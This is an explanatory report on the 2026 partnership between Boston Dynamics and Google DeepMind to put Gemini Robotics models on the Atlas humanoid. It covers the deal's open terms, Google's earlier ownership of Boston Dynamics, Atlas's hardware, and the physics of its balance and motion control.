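# The Boston Dynamics and Google DeepMind partnership to run the Atlas humanoid on Gemini Robotics models

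## What the two companies announced in January 2026

Boston Dynamics, a robotics company in Waltham, Massachusetts, makes Atlas, an electric humanoid robot roughly the size of a person. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, develops Gemini Robotics, a family of AI models for controlling robots. On 5 January 2026, at the CES technology trade show in Las Vegas, the two companies announced a partnership to put Gemini Robotics models into Atlas and to develop new models together for industrial work, beginning with car making.

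Hyundai Motor Group, the South Korean carmaker, was the majority shareholder of Boston Dynamics when the partnership was announced. It had become the sole owner by July 2026, according to Carscoops' *Hyundai Now Fully Owns The Robot Maker* (2026). Hyundai hosted the press event, plans to mass-produce Atlas, and wants to use the robots in its own factories first. Google had also owned Boston Dynamics for several years after buying it in 2013.

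### The commitments and the reasons for them

In a short, cautiously worded announcement, Boston Dynamics (2026) wrote that the two teams "aim to integrate" Gemini Robotics foundation models with the new Atlas. A foundation model is a large neural network that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Google built Gemini Robotics on Gemini, its general model for text, images and other media. Researchers at both companies expected to start work on the project within months. They would focus on getting humanoid robots to do a wide range of industrial tasks, first in the automotive industry.

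Boston Dynamics (2026) made the more tangible promise in a separate product release the same day. It reported that it had already committed every Atlas it would deploy in 2026 to Google DeepMind and the Robotics Metaplant Application Center (RMAC), the Atlas training and test site at Hyundai's car plant in Georgia. DeepMind's researchers would therefore have their own fleet to experiment on and would not have to send each new model to Boston Dynamics for a trial.

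Alberto Rodriguez, who directs robot behavior for Atlas at Boston Dynamics, said his team needed a partner to help "establish new kinds of visual-language-action models for these complex robots". He thought no one was better suited than DeepMind to make the models reliable and scalable. A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs robot movements. Carolina Parada, who heads robotics at DeepMind, said her team had developed Gemini Robotics to bring AI into the physical world and wanted to explore what was possible with Atlas while developing further models.

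Both companies spoke of new models because they had no finished one to install on Atlas. Google's newest vision-language-action (VLA) model in January was Gemini Robotics 1.5, which The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Gemini Robotics models will power Boston Dynamics' Atlas* described at the time. Six months later, Parada (2026) wrote in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that Google's earlier models had controlled only a humanoid's upper body, for table-top tasks, and that version 2 was the first to control the whole body. Her main example was Apollo 2, a humanoid from the Texas company Apptronik. By Google's own account, then, no Gemini Robotics model had controlled a humanoid's legs when the partners announced their plan to integrate the models with Atlas.

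Robert Playter, then chief executive of Boston Dynamics, told Wired in remarks reprinted by TechSpot that he wanted robots that are "contextually aware" of their surroundings and can use their hands on any object. He considered Hyundai's factories a perfect place to start. Conventional industrial robots already handle the jobs that repeat exactly. The remaining jobs are hard to automate "because the tasks vary so much", Playter told the trade journalist Steve Crowe (Crowe 2026, *Boston Dynamics, Google reunite on next-gen Atlas humanoid*). Parada, also quoted by TechSpot, called cars "a great place to start" and expected to move on to other applications. Hyundai Motor Group argued in *CES 2026* that a general-purpose "brain" is most useful in a body that can also do many different tasks well.

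The executives did not quite agree on which part of the robot's control Google would take over. In a television interview during CES week, available on Dailymotion, Playter said that Boston Dynamics would keep the low-level motor control and Gemini Robotics would orchestrate tasks that last minutes or longer (the interviewer calls him only "Robert", but he is evidently the speaker). That describes a planner, which Google calls an embodied reasoning model. It is a vision-language model that plans and tracks a physical task and calls other software, such as a VLA, to carry it out. Rodriguez, however, had asked for VLAs, which produce the movements themselves. The two accounts are compatible if Google supplies both kinds of model and Boston Dynamics keeps the layer beneath them, which holds the robot upright and drives its motors, but the announcement does not make clear whether this is the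 arrangement.

### One factory job, and the terms it takes to describe it

Most of the vocabulary can be explained with one factory job, parts sequencing, which means putting car parts into racks in the order the cars on the line need them. The order matters because a car plant builds different versions of a car on the same line. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hyundai's Georgia plant to use Boston Dynamics' Atlas humanoid robot from October* (July 2025), a Boston Dynamics spokesperson named parts sequencing as Atlas's first task. By CES, the company had completed a proof of concept for Hyundai, Crowe reported. For example, the next car might need a black engine cover, which has to go from a bin into the fourth slot of a rack.

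Atlas has 56 degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move. Each is usually one joint axis, so an elbow that only bends has one. To lift the cover out of the bin, the control software has to set a target for every joint involved and keep updating those targets as the arm moves. The right targets depend on the robot's embodiment, meaning its shape, joints and sensors. A two-armed robot on a fixed stand would need different joint movements to handle the same engine cover, and it could not walk to the rack. Parada described transferring skills from one body to another as "incredibly difficult", which is one reason DeepMind needs real Atlas robots and cannot rely on data it recorded with other machines.

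A policy is the program or network that maps what a robot senses to what it does next. An engineer can write one by hand, telling the robot to move its gripper to set coordinates, close it and lift, but this fails if somebody moves the bin. Engineers can instead train a neural network on demonstrations. Boston Dynamics makes heavy use of teleoperation, the remote control of a robot by a person, to collect them. An operator in a virtual-reality headset steers Atlas through the task many times while a computer records the camera images and the movements. Training then adjusts the network until it produces similar movements from similar images. At RMAC, a dedicated data operations team collects demonstrations by either operating Atlas remotely or having a person wear sensors and perform the task, according to an August 2026 report by the Korean business newspaper E-Daily.

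Playter said in the television interview that if a person can teleoperate a robot through a factory task, engineers can "pretty much" get an autonomous policy for it, and that his company had done so several times before Google joined. TechSpot's description of Atlas's intelligence up to then as limited to scripted performances therefore understates it. Playter was unhappy with the pace, because a humanoid will have to do hundreds of tasks in a factory. He wanted training for a new task to take a day or two.

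In its release for the show, Hyundai Motor Group listed almost the same capability as a feature Atlas already had, saying that most tasks could be taught in under a day. Axios' *Hyundai plans 30,000 humanoid robots a year for factories by 2028* (2026) repeated the figure. Playter's version deserves more trust because he still described fast training as work to be done, even though he was selling the same robot.

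A policy that can only move black engine covers into slot four is of little use, and this is where the language part of a VLA comes in. The operator's recordings carry a written label, such as "put the black cover in slot four", and the network receives the label along with the images. After enough varied examples, a new sentence can call up a different movement from the same network. In symbols, if *o* stands for the current camera images and joint readings and *l* for the instruction, the policy π computes

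π(*o*, *l*) = (*a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₕ)

where each *a* is a list of targets, one for every degree of freedom under the model's control. The whole output is an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements that the model predicts in one step and the robot then carries out. If a chunk covered 50 moments and all 56 of Atlas's degrees of freedom, the model would output 2,800 numbers at once. (The 50 is only for illustration.) Chunks exist because a large network takes time to compute an answer, and an arm that stopped to wait for each one would move in jerks. The price is slower reaction. If the cover slips from the hand halfway through a chunk, the later movements in that chunk rest on an image from before the slip.

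The main reason to start from a foundation model is that demonstrations are expensive. Parada told Crowe that real-world data is expensive to collect, and that DeepMind was exploring ways for Atlas to learn without having seen every object in advance. A network that has already learned from many images and texts what covers, bins and racks look like should need fewer hours of teleoperation to handle an unfamiliar cover, though for Atlas this was still an expectation in January 2026. Parada also said that a robot can learn almost anything a person can consistently demonstrate through teleoperation, but not tasks that call for sensors it lacks. Consistency matters because a task that human operators fumble gives the network poor examples to copy.

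### Atlas on stage

At the press event, Boston Dynamics also showed Atlas to the public for the first time. The robot got up from the floor of a hotel ballroom, walked around the stage for several minutes, waved to the crowd and swiveled its head. An engineer controlled it remotely from nearby, according to WBUR's *Hyundai and Boston Dynamics unveil humanoid robot Atlas at CES* (2026). Zachary Jackowski, the company's general manager for Atlas, told the audience that in real life the robot would move around on its own.

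Robot makers seldom demonstrate humanoids live and prefer edited video, because a fall in front of cameras is embarrassing. Atlas did not fall during the show, which is good evidence that its motors, joints and balance control worked well enough for a live audience. A human pilot cannot steady dozens of joints by hand, so software has to do most of the balancing.

The performance was not evidence of autonomy, though, because a robot unable to choose its own actions could have given it. The autonomy that matters in a factory requires a policy to choose the next action from sensor data, and here the engineer chose the actions. The robot also had no task on stage that could have tested a policy, such as finding a part in a bin, grasping it or placing it in a slot.

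The performance could not have shown anything about Gemini either, because the joint research had not started. The robot on stage was the prototype from 2024, and the product version, which is going to DeepMind, appeared only as a static blue model. Boston Dynamics ran more demonstrations at its booth that week, and Crowe noted that some were autonomous and some teleoperated. A video clip from CES therefore proves little about autonomy unless it comes with a statement of who or what was controlling the robot.

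### A research partnership with commercial plans

Several news reports made the deal sound more finished than the announcement did. The Decoder's headline said Gemini Robotics models "will power" Atlas, although the article correctly mentions joint research. WBUR described DeepMind as supplying its technology to Boston Dynamics robots, as a vendor would. TechSpot went furthest, reporting that the deal included Spot, the company's four-legged robot, and that Gemini-powered Atlas robots would soon start tests in Hyundai's car factories, neither of which the announcement mentions.

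Under a product contract, a supplier owes the customer something definite, such as a specific version of a model that performs to an agreed standard by an agreed date, and the customer has a claim if it does not arrive. Research partners owe each other effort and access, so they may find that the approach does not work, or that a different model works better, without breaking a promise. The phrases "aim to integrate", "joint research effort" and "explore what's possible" all describe a research partnership. In Hyundai's release, the partners likewise "aim to accelerate research" on models that control complex robots.

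When his interviewer called the DeepMind tie a research relationship, Playter corrected him and said it was also a commercial one. He said Boston Dynamics would build 200 to 300 robots and use them to collect data in Hyundai's factories, at DeepMind's facilities and at its own. The partners would develop the technology and then commercialize it together, with parts sequencing for Hyundai as the first application. This is the fullest public account of how the arrangement is supposed to work, but it comes from a chief executive talking on television, so it is better read as a statement of intent than as a summary of a contract. The intent seems to have lasted, since Hyundai's investor briefings describe RMAC as a place that will train robots with AI systems developed with DeepMind, according to eWeek's *Hyundai Plans 25,000 ‘Atlas’ Humanoid Robots for Factories by 2028*, which cites the Korean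 news agency Yonhap.

The announcement omits most of the terms a lawyer or an investor would look for first, and no later statement of them had turned up by early December 2026.

Neither company has disclosed the deal's price or explained whether DeepMind pays for its Atlas robots or Boston Dynamics pays for the models. The product release mentions "additional customers" who will follow Hyundai and DeepMind, which suggests that DeepMind is a customer for the hardware, but the wording could just as easily be imprecise.

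The evidence on exclusivity is indirect, but Google has clearly not reserved its robot models for Atlas. TechSpot recalled that Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, had compared his plans for Gemini in robotics with Android, Google's operating system for phones of many brands. In her July 2026 post, Parada thanked Apptronik and the German company Agile Robots as partners alongside Boston Dynamics. Hyundai has kept other options open too. In *Nvidia and Hyundai deepen their robotics push around Atlas*, Constantin (2026) reported in June that the carmaker was expanding its alliance with the chip company Nvidia, with Atlas at its center. The deal might still include a narrower form of exclusivity, such as an agreement by Google not to let rival humanoids use a version trained on Atlas data. Crowe found it unclear how the deal would affect Boston Dynamics' existing AI work with Toyota Research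 Institute.

Ownership of the data and the resulting models may be the most valuable of the open terms. If Playter's plan holds, several hundred robots will record how work gets done inside Hyundai's plants and in two companies' laboratories. TechSpot wrote, without attributing the claim to anyone, that these recordings will improve Gemini. If that is right, Hyundai's factory data could end up improving models that Google also offers to Apptronik, a direct competitor of Boston Dynamics. Outsiders cannot tell whether the contract forbids this, but if it does, Google gets much less out of the partnership than the Android comparison implies.

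The companies have also not published a date by which a Gemini model should be doing a job on Atlas, or the success rate it would need. Hyundai's published targets are for Atlas to sequence parts in its factories from 2028 and assemble components by 2030, but those apply whatever software the robot runs. Google meanwhile introduced a newer VLA in November, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes as the company's most capable so far.

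## Google's ownership, sale and return to Boston Dynamics

Google owned Boston Dynamics from December 2013 until February 2018. By most accounts, it got no product and little cooperation from the purchase. The January 2026 partnership is Google's second attempt to combine its software with these robots, and this time another company pays for the hardware.

### Four years as owner

Google bought Boston Dynamics at the end of a six-month period in which it acquired eight robotics companies, according to Tobe (2013), *Google makes 8 big robotic investments*. The others included Schaft, a Japanese start-up developing a humanoid, and Industrial Perception, which made a vision system for loading and unloading trucks, according to Robohub's *Stifled ambitions* (2017). Andy Rubin, a co-founder of Google's Android phone software, ran the new division. Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, compared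 the robotics effort to Android, recalling that Rubin's "last big bet, Android, started off as a crazy idea".

Boston Dynamics already had more than 80 engineers and scientists and a steady business in paid research, much of it for the US military. Vanian (2016) noted in *Google Reportedly Selling This High-Profile Robotics Company* that DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency) and the Marine Corps had paid for a four-legged robot to haul cargo over rough terrain. Google did not publish the price it paid for the company, and the two outside estimates that Tobe (2016) repeated in *Google puts Boston Dynamics up for sale* are too far apart to be much use. One was $60 million plus extensive stock options, and the other was $500 million.

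Rubin left in October 2014, and Google failed to find a lasting replacement. In March 2016 Bloomberg News reported that Alphabet, Google's parent company, wanted to sell Boston Dynamics. Bloomberg had seen records of internal meetings and emails that had been circulating on a forum for Google employees. Nearly everything published since about the reasons for the sale relies on that one story, so the retellings do not corroborate one another. However, the documents behind the story quote named people.

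The main complaint was that the work took too much time and money. Alphabet's executives did not expect a marketable product within the next few years. The Christian Science Monitor's *Google looks to sell robot-maker Boston Dynamics* quotes Jonathan Rosenberg, an adviser to Page, as saying the robotics group "cannot spend 30-plus percent of our resources on things that take ten years". Marc Raibert, who founded Boston Dynamics, replied that his team's work was "the only way to get to a product".

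The company also fitted badly into Google. It had wanted to stay independent, but Google placed it in a robotics division called Replicant, where its engineers were reluctant to work with the other teams. Aaron Edsinger, who directed robotics at Google in San Francisco, had tried to develop a cheap electric four-legged robot with the Boston Dynamics engineers and complained of "a bit of a brick wall around the division", according to Tobe. When Google moved its other robotics groups into its X research laboratory in December 2015, it left Boston Dynamics out.

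A video of a humanoid walking through snow and getting up after being shoved drew almost 15 million viewers. Courtney Hohne, the communications director at X, warned colleagues by email that some people online found it "terrifying, ready to take humans' jobs". She did not want Google to comment on the video.

The first of these reasons has held up best. Alphabet was right that a humanoid product was years away, since Boston Dynamics did not unveil a product version of Atlas until almost ten years later. But Alphabet was too pessimistic about the company's other robots. Crowe reported that Boston Dynamics deployed more than 500 robots in 2025 and took in around $130 million from Spot and Stretch, its robot for unloading trailers.

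The press named Amazon and Toyota's research institute, which later became Boston Dynamics' AI partner, as possible buyers. In June 2017, SoftBank, a Japanese technology group, announced an agreement with Alphabet to buy Boston Dynamics, without disclosing the terms. Many histories therefore date the sale to 2017, but SoftBank (2020) dates the acquisition to February 2018. Fortune's *SoftBank Will Buy 2 Robotics Businesses From Google Parent Alphabet* (2017) reported that SoftBank had also said it would buy Schaft, but SoftBank never completed that purchase.

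The first public price for Boston Dynamics came with SoftBank's sale. In December 2020, Hyundai Motor Group and its chairman, Euisun Chung, agreed to take control in a deal that valued the company at $1.1 billion, and they completed it in 2021. Crowe gives the cost as $880 million, which would be 80 percent of that valuation. SoftBank kept a minority stake, and Hyundai reached full ownership in 2026. Google's purchase and sale prices were not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it made or lost money on the company.

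Alphabet kept working on robots after it sold Boston Dynamics. It closed another unit, Everyday Robots, which built wheeled helper robots, in 2023, according to Сизов (2026) in *Google представляє штучний інтелект Gemini для роботів*, a Ukrainian version of a Bloomberg story. DeepMind continued to work on the software, and its RT-1 and RT-2 models, forerunners of Gemini Robotics, helped robots learn from human demonstrations.

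### The way back

DeepMind released the first Gemini Robotics models in March 2025. By June, *Gemini 2.5 for robotics and embodied intelligence* (Graesser and Xia, 2025) had listed Boston Dynamics, Agile Robots, Agility Robotics and Enchanted Tools as "trusted testers" of Gemini Robotics-ER, Google's embodied reasoning model. This was a fairly loose tie, since trusted testers get early access to a model and any robotics company could join the waiting list.

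In November 2025 DeepMind hired Aaron Saunders, who had just stepped down as chief technology officer of Boston Dynamics, as its vice president of hardware engineering. Semafor's *Google DeepMind hires Boston Dynamics CTO, deepens push into robotics* (2025) reported the hire on 21 November, about six weeks before CES. Saunders had spent nearly two decades at Boston Dynamics, where he led engineering from 2018 and became chief technology officer in 2021, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind taps Boston Dynamics' former CTO*. He therefore led the technical side while the company developed the electric Atlas.

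Neither company has described the hire as the first step of the partnership, and they were already working together as tester and supplier. DeepMind's researchers are trying to write models for a complicated body that another company designed, and the hire gives them a colleague who knows why its engineers built it as they did.

The new arrangement avoids much of what went wrong the first time. As owner, Google had to fund Boston Dynamics while it waited for a product. Hyundai now pays, and it has more reason to be patient because it wants the robots for its own factories. Google supplies models and does not own a humanoid maker, so if Atlas disappoints, DeepMind will have lost some research effort and can apply what it learned to other robots. Any anger about jobs is also likely to be directed at Hyundai first. There was friction between teams under Google, whose managers had the authority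 to order cooperation but did not get it. Boston Dynamics says it sought out a partner this time. Crowe noted that Raibert, who now heads a research institute funded by Hyundai, attended the announcement in Las Vegas.

Google has given up control in exchange. It cannot order Boston Dynamics to change the design of a hand or share factory recordings, and it cannot stop Hyundai from trying another developer's model. Any such right has to come from the contract, which is not public.

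### A model for every robot maker

Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over running DeepMind in August 2026, explained the thinking behind this in late September at AI Agenda Live, a San Francisco event held by the technology publication The Information. Jessica Lessin, the publication's founder and editor-in-chief, interviewed him.

Sources give Koray Kavukcuoglu different titles. Lessin calls him the CEO of Google DeepMind in *In Robotics, Google Goes Android to Tesla’s Apple*, but the description of her video interview with him, The Information's *Koray Kavukcuoglu's First Interview Since Taking Over Google DeepMind*, calls him "Google's Chief AI Architect". Google's *Be in the know of what’s next*, which promotes a podcast with him, calls him "Google DeepMind SVP and Chief AI Architect". That matches Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish engineer named to lead Google DeepMind*, which reported in August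 that he would lead the laboratory as senior vice president, keep his company-wide role as architect and report to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet. "CEO" describes his job but does not seem to be his formal title. Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind when the Atlas partnership began, became its chair.

An article by 李 on the Chinese business site Wallstreetcn, *谷歌机器人战略* ("Google's robot strategy"), summarized the interview. Kavukcuoglu said that Google's strength is its models, not the robot's chassis. He wanted to work with other robotics companies so they could use Google's system to safely put intelligence into all robots. He did not rule out a Google humanoid, but said the models and the partners were the priority for now. Tesla and the start-up Figure, by contrast, are each building their own humanoid.

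He also presented robot control as a natural extension of Gemini, arguing that one underlying model that handles text, images and sound can learn to control robots, so Google need not develop a separate model for each task. He cited Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, as evidence that AI can work in the physical world at scale. Waymo is only partly relevant to Atlas, because a car steers, accelerates and brakes without touching anything, while a robot that sequences parts must constantly handle objects and control dozens of joints.

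### How far the Android comparison holds

Google made the comparison with Android before reporters did. According to The Decoder, Hassabis told Wired in 2025 that the plan was "a bit like an Android play". He wanted a version of Gemini that would work "almost out-of-the-box across any body configuration", humanoid or not. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* product page has a similar slogan, "The intelligence layer to power any kind of robot".

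The Android comparison describes the business well. Google wrote Android and let other companies build the phones. According to 李, who cites The Information, when people asked in 2007 and 2008 whether Google would make a phone itself, co-founder Sergey Brin answered much as Kavukcuoglu did about humanoids. Google was then working with HTC and the network operator T-Mobile on Android devices, and its own Pixel phones came later. The 2013 purchases were an exception to this approach, because Google put the co-founder of Android in charge of robotics and then bought the companies that made the machines.

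The comparison also works technically for Google's planner, the embodied reasoning model. When an Android app needs a photograph, it sends a request to the operating system, and a driver written for that phone's camera controls the hardware. Graesser and Xia show a similar arrangement with a robot. They gave Gemini 2.5 a list of commands the robot accepted, such as opening a gripper or moving it to a position, and asked for code to put a banana in a bowl. In one of its two solutions, the model determined that the right arm could not reach the bowl and used the left arm to move the bowl closer. The model needed no training on that robot, because the software behind the commands converted each one into joint movements. A company with a different robot could supply its own version of the commands and keep the same planner.

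A VLA lacks this protection because it produces the movements itself, and the right joint targets differ between robots. Engineers can correct for different arm proportions with geometry, for example by having the model specify where the hand should go and letting other software calculate the angles. Contact is much harder to correct for. How hard the fingers press, how far the arm gives under a load and what the cameras can see past the hand all vary from robot to robot, and no specification sheet covers them fully. The model has to learn them from data recorded on the robot or from a very good simulation.

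Such data is scarce. A chess AI can download millions of games, as Semafor pointed out, but there is no comparable archive of robots handling car parts. Simulation helps, although training that works very well in a virtual world can fail in the real one. Kanishka Rao, a robotics director at DeepMind, told reporters in July 2026 that robots still learn far less efficiently than humans, who can correct themselves after one or two mistakes, according to Сизов.

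This weakens the comparison more if each new body needs a lot of data. There is some evidence that a little can be enough. Graesser and Xia got a two-armed research robot called ALOHA to pack boxes and fold a dress by giving Gemini 2.5 ten demonstrations per task in its input, without retraining it. If ten demonstrations per task were enough for a humanoid in a factory, Hassabis's "almost out-of-the-box" would be fair. But ALOHA does not have to keep its balance, and the demonstrations still had to suit that robot. Boston Dynamics evidently expects Atlas to need far more data, since it plans to use 200 to 300 robots to collect it.

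For now, Google's work on Atlas looks more like joint development with one manufacturer than like licensing an operating system. This strengthens Boston Dynamics' position. Phone makers that adopted Android brought Google customers, but Google could write the software without them. A robot maker provides the body and the recordings that the model learns from, and in Hyundai's case the factories as well.

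Gemini Robotics is also less open than Android, whose core code Google published for anyone to use. Google has released the planner of the Gemini Robotics 2 generation through its developer platform, but at launch it offered the VLA only to early-access partners and a little over 100 trusted testers, Сизов reported. In September 2026, however, Google made Intrinsic Core, the basis of its industrial robotics platform, open source, including software for control, motion planning and grasping. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Google Is Giving Away ‘The Android Of Robotics’* that Pichai called this product the "Android of robotics". Koetsier expects Google to earn its money from Gemini models and cloud services on top of it, and notes that Intrinsic Core and Gemini Robotics 2 did not yet work together.

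The need for data from each robot body also gives Google a reason to build its own humanoid eventually. It could then record as much as it wanted without negotiating over who owns the data, and Saunders, who already works there, could lead the engineering. There is no sign that Google has started, and its humanoid would compete with the companies whose robots its models now depend on.

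## The Atlas robot: body, hands and motion control

Any Gemini model for Atlas has to work with the robot's body, which Boston Dynamics has replaced twice since the start of 2024. The hydraulic Atlas, known for its parkour videos, stood 1.5 m tall, weighed 89 kg and had 28 joints, according to Robotics 24/7's *Atlas Humanoid Robot Gets a Grip in New Videos From Boston Dynamics*. It was a research machine and was not for sale. Its joints were driven by pressurized oil, some of which leaked. Scott Kuindersma, who directs robotics research at the company, recalled "a thin coat of oil" in the old laboratory, as quoted by the trade site The Robot Report.

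Boston Dynamics retired the hydraulic Atlas in April 2024 and introduced an electric one with a broader range of movement, according to Drives & Controls' *Hydraulic humanoid retires and electric successor is revealed*. The company wanted a simpler, quieter and more efficient machine, according to Boston Dynamics' *Atlas Evolution from Research Robot to Industrial Humanoid* (2026). One drawback was that an electric motor must constantly correct itself to hold a position, whereas oil pressure had kept the hydraulic joints stiff. The electric prototype was 1.75 m tall and weighed 90 kg. In October 2025 it sorted roof racks on its own at Hyundai's plant in Georgia, according to The Decoder's *Boston Dynamics unveils production Atlas designed for warehouses and factory floors*.

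The production version of January 2026 is taller, at 1.9 m, but still weighs 90 kg. It is also much simpler. *Training a Humanoid Robot for Hard Work*, by Rodriguez, Rozen-Levy and Kamidi, reports that its body uses only two types of actuator (the motor units that turn the joints) and that its left and right limbs are identical. No cables cross the joints, so a joint can keep turning in one direction without twisting them. The feet extend equally far in front and behind, and Atlas walks backward as well as forward. In a narrow aisle, it can therefore take a part from a shelf, rotate its torso and walk off without turning its feet around.

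### What the specifications mean in a factory

Atlas has 56 degrees of freedom, probably including its hands, but Boston Dynamics' sales sheet for the production robot, *Embodied Manufacturing Intelligence* (2026), does not break down the total by body part. The hand that the company showed in October has 13, so two hands would leave 30 for the rest of the body. That is enough for six in each leg, seven in each arm and four in the waist and neck, though this split is a guess. If it is roughly right, almost half of Atlas's joint targets are for its fingers.

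Atlas has a stated reach of 2.3 m. This is most likely the height it can reach above the floor, because no arm on a 1.9 m robot extends that far from the shoulder. If so, Atlas could reach the upper shelves of ordinary storage racks.

Atlas can lift 50 kg for an instant, 30 kg on a sustained basis and 20 kg with one hand. The sustained limit matters most for a job that repeats all day, and it is above the weight of the 23 kg boxes that Boston Dynamics' Stretch robot unloads from trucks. The specification sheet does not specify how many lifts per hour count as "sustained" or how far from the body Atlas can hold any of the three weights.

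A battery charge lasts four hours, or two with heavy lifting. The robot walks to a charging station and changes its own battery in three minutes. With heavy lifting, it would need about four changes in an eight-hour shift, which would take 12 minutes plus walking time. Charging takes an hour and a half, less than the two-hour running time, so one spare set per robot should keep it working around the clock.

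Atlas can work in temperatures from -20 to 40 °C, which covers an unheated loading dock in winter and most factory halls in summer. Its IP67 rating means it keeps out dust and survives brief immersion in water, so workers can wash it. They can also replace an arm, a leg, a hand or the head within minutes, which shortens delays on an assembly line where one stopped machine can hold up the rest.

The sheet does not list how fast Atlas walks, how accurately it places a part or how many parts it handles in an hour, all of which a plant manager would want to know.

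### Hands, touch, cameras and computer

The electric prototype had three-fingered grippers with seven degrees of freedom each. Each finger and the thumb had two actuators, and the thumb had one more to rotate it, according to heise online's *Three-finger gripper*. The grippers had touch sensors and a camera in the palm, and Atlas could detect when it had dropped something, according to Boston Dynamics' *Ask a Roboticist Meet Karl*.

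On 1 October 2026 the company presented a hand with a thumb and three fingers. The thumb has four degrees of freedom and each finger has three. In the accompanying video, Atlas put a bit into a power drill, gripped the drill, pressed its button and made a hole in a piece of wood. It also screwed a small nut onto a bolt with its fingertips, 김동호 (2026) reports in *드릴로 구멍 뚫고 너트 조이고*, an article in the South Korean newspaper Financial News. Pressure sensors on the fingertips and palm measure where an object presses and how hard. This helps with the nut because the fingers hide it from the cameras when the robot has to feel whether the thread has caught.

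To find out whether Atlas needed a little finger, staff bound their own little fingers to their ring fingers for a day and noted what they could no longer do. They concluded that another finger was not worth three more actuators (Фокин, 2026, *Робот Atlas остался без мизинца*, "The Atlas robot is left without a little finger"). The hand is slightly larger than an average human one, so it can hold tools made for people. The actuator in a joint is a module that a technician can replace. Rodriguez called hands "a ruthless design trade-off" in an IEEE Spectrum interview quoted in *How Atlas' Four Finger Robot Hand Gets Superhuman Grip and Control* (Lee, 2026). He thought many competing designs sacrificed reliability and ease of manufacture.

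A video of successful attempts doesn't show how often the hand fails, so it can't establish whether the hand is ready for a production line. Although The Robot Report described the production model in January as having a new four-fingered hand, Rodriguez and his colleagues were still using the old grippers for demanding work that spring and had only "started experimenting" with a more dexterous one, which is another reason for caution.

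For model training, the new hand is partly a new embodiment, because demonstrations recorded with the old grippers contain no values for the 12 degrees of freedom that the two new hands add. Engineers can convert some of the old recordings, for example by keeping the wrist movements, but the recordings contain no examples of finger movements that the old grippers could not make.

Atlas has a 360-degree camera view. Its designers put cameras in the head, where the body blocks less of the view, and the head tilts so the robot can look at the ground or at an object in its hands. They had to balance sensor placement against waterproofing and impact protection, according to Vision Systems Design's *Inside Atlas* (2026).

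The on-board computer is the least documented component. The Decoder reports that it uses Nvidia chips, while the sales sheet omits it. Its capacity will limit how large a model Atlas can run without a network connection. Balance control has to run on the robot, because otherwise a lost connection could make it fall. A planner that makes a decision every few seconds could run on a computer elsewhere in the building.

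### Why a heavy part involves the whole body

The torque on a joint, or turning force, grows with the distance of the load. For a part of mass *m* held at a horizontal distance *d* from the shoulders, the torque is

τ = *m* × *g* × *d*

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². A 30 kg part held 0.3 m in front of the shoulders produces 88 newton-metres (N·m). At 0.7 m it produces 206 N·m, which the two arms share, in addition to the torque from their own weight.

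If this were the only difficulty, stronger shoulder motors would solve it. A robot bolted to the floor needs little more than that, but Atlas can tip over. Suppose its toes end 0.13 m in front of its ankles, its own weight acts directly above the ankles, and the part is 0.7 m in front of them. (The foot length is only for illustration.) The torques around the toes are then

part: 30 × 9.81 × (0.70 − 0.13) ≈ 168 N·m forward

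robot: 90 × 9.81 × 0.13 ≈ 115 N·m backward

The robot falls forward, no matter how strong its shoulders are. With the part at 0.3 m, the forward torque is only 50 N·m, so the robot stays upright.

To hold the part at 0.7 m, Atlas has to move its own center of mass at least 6 cm behind its ankles, and about 23 cm behind them to bring the combined weight directly over the ankles. It bends at the ankles, knees and hips to do this, but its shoulders also move back, so the arms have to reach farther, which adds to the torque on the shoulders. Accelerating the part upward also takes more force than holding it still. Software that moved the arms to the part first and adjusted the legs afterward would react too late, so whole-body control coordinates the legs, torso, arms and hands at once.

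### Planning a movement with model predictive control

For years Boston Dynamics has done this with model predictive control, a method that predicts the results of possible actions and chooses the best ones. The software repeatedly solves a problem of the form

minimize Σ *c*(*x*ₖ, *u*ₖ), subject to *x*ₖ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₖ, *u*ₖ)

Here *x* is the robot's state (its posture and speed), *u* is an action, and *k* counts short steps into the near future. The model *f* predicts the next state from the current state and action. The cost *c* is high when the robot strays from its task or comes close to falling. Further conditions rule out impossible actions, such as a torque beyond a motor's limit. Boston Dynamics' *Flipping the Script with Atlas* describes the controller as computing "the best thing to do right now" for the sake of the motion ahead. The controller then measures the state again and solves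 a new problem, so prediction errors have little time to build up.

The controller's model has to be detailed enough to make accurate predictions but simple enough to compute while the robot is moving. For parkour and dancing, the company's engineers modeled the robot as little more than a single mass with a certain resistance to rotation. To let it carry things, they added the motion of every joint, the momentum of every limb and the forces between robot and object to the model, according to Boston Dynamics' *Picking Up Momentum*. The controller could then lean the robot back before it picked up something very heavy.

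With the larger model, the hydraulic Atlas jumped while holding a 7.5 kg plank and jogged over boxes with a 15.9 kg bar. In a simulation, it stood on one foot and used the inertia of a pole in its hands to stay upright when a basketball hit it at 20 m/s. It fell without the pole. An outside team had used a related idea in *Walking on Partial Footholds Including Line Contacts with the Humanoid Robot Atlas* (2016). The team's robot shifted pressure around each foot to find how much of it had support, and moved its upper body to regain balance.

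Suppose that an operator or a policy now asks for Atlas's right hand to be above a bin half a second from now. The controller gets from there to the motors roughly as follows:

1. Sensors measure the angle and speed of each joint and the tilt of the body, and software combines them into an estimate of the current state.
2. The predictive controller searches for a movement of the entire body that brings the hand to the target and keeps the robot balanced. The result includes an acceleration for each joint and the forces that the feet should exert on the floor.
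3. The laws of motion convert these accelerations and forces into a torque for each joint.
4. The motors apply the torques, the sensors measure what happened, and the cycle starts again.

In its textbook form, which the company's software may refine, the third step is

**τ** = *M*(*q*)*q̈* + *h*(*q*, *q̇*) − *J*ᵀ*F*

The joint positions are *q*, their speeds *q̇* and their accelerations *q̈*. *M* describes how the robot's mass resists acceleration in its current posture, and *h* covers gravity and the effects of speed. *F* contains the forces that the floor and the load exert on the robot. *J*ᵀ converts these forces into torques at the joints, and for a single shoulder it reduces to the distance *d* in the earlier calculation.

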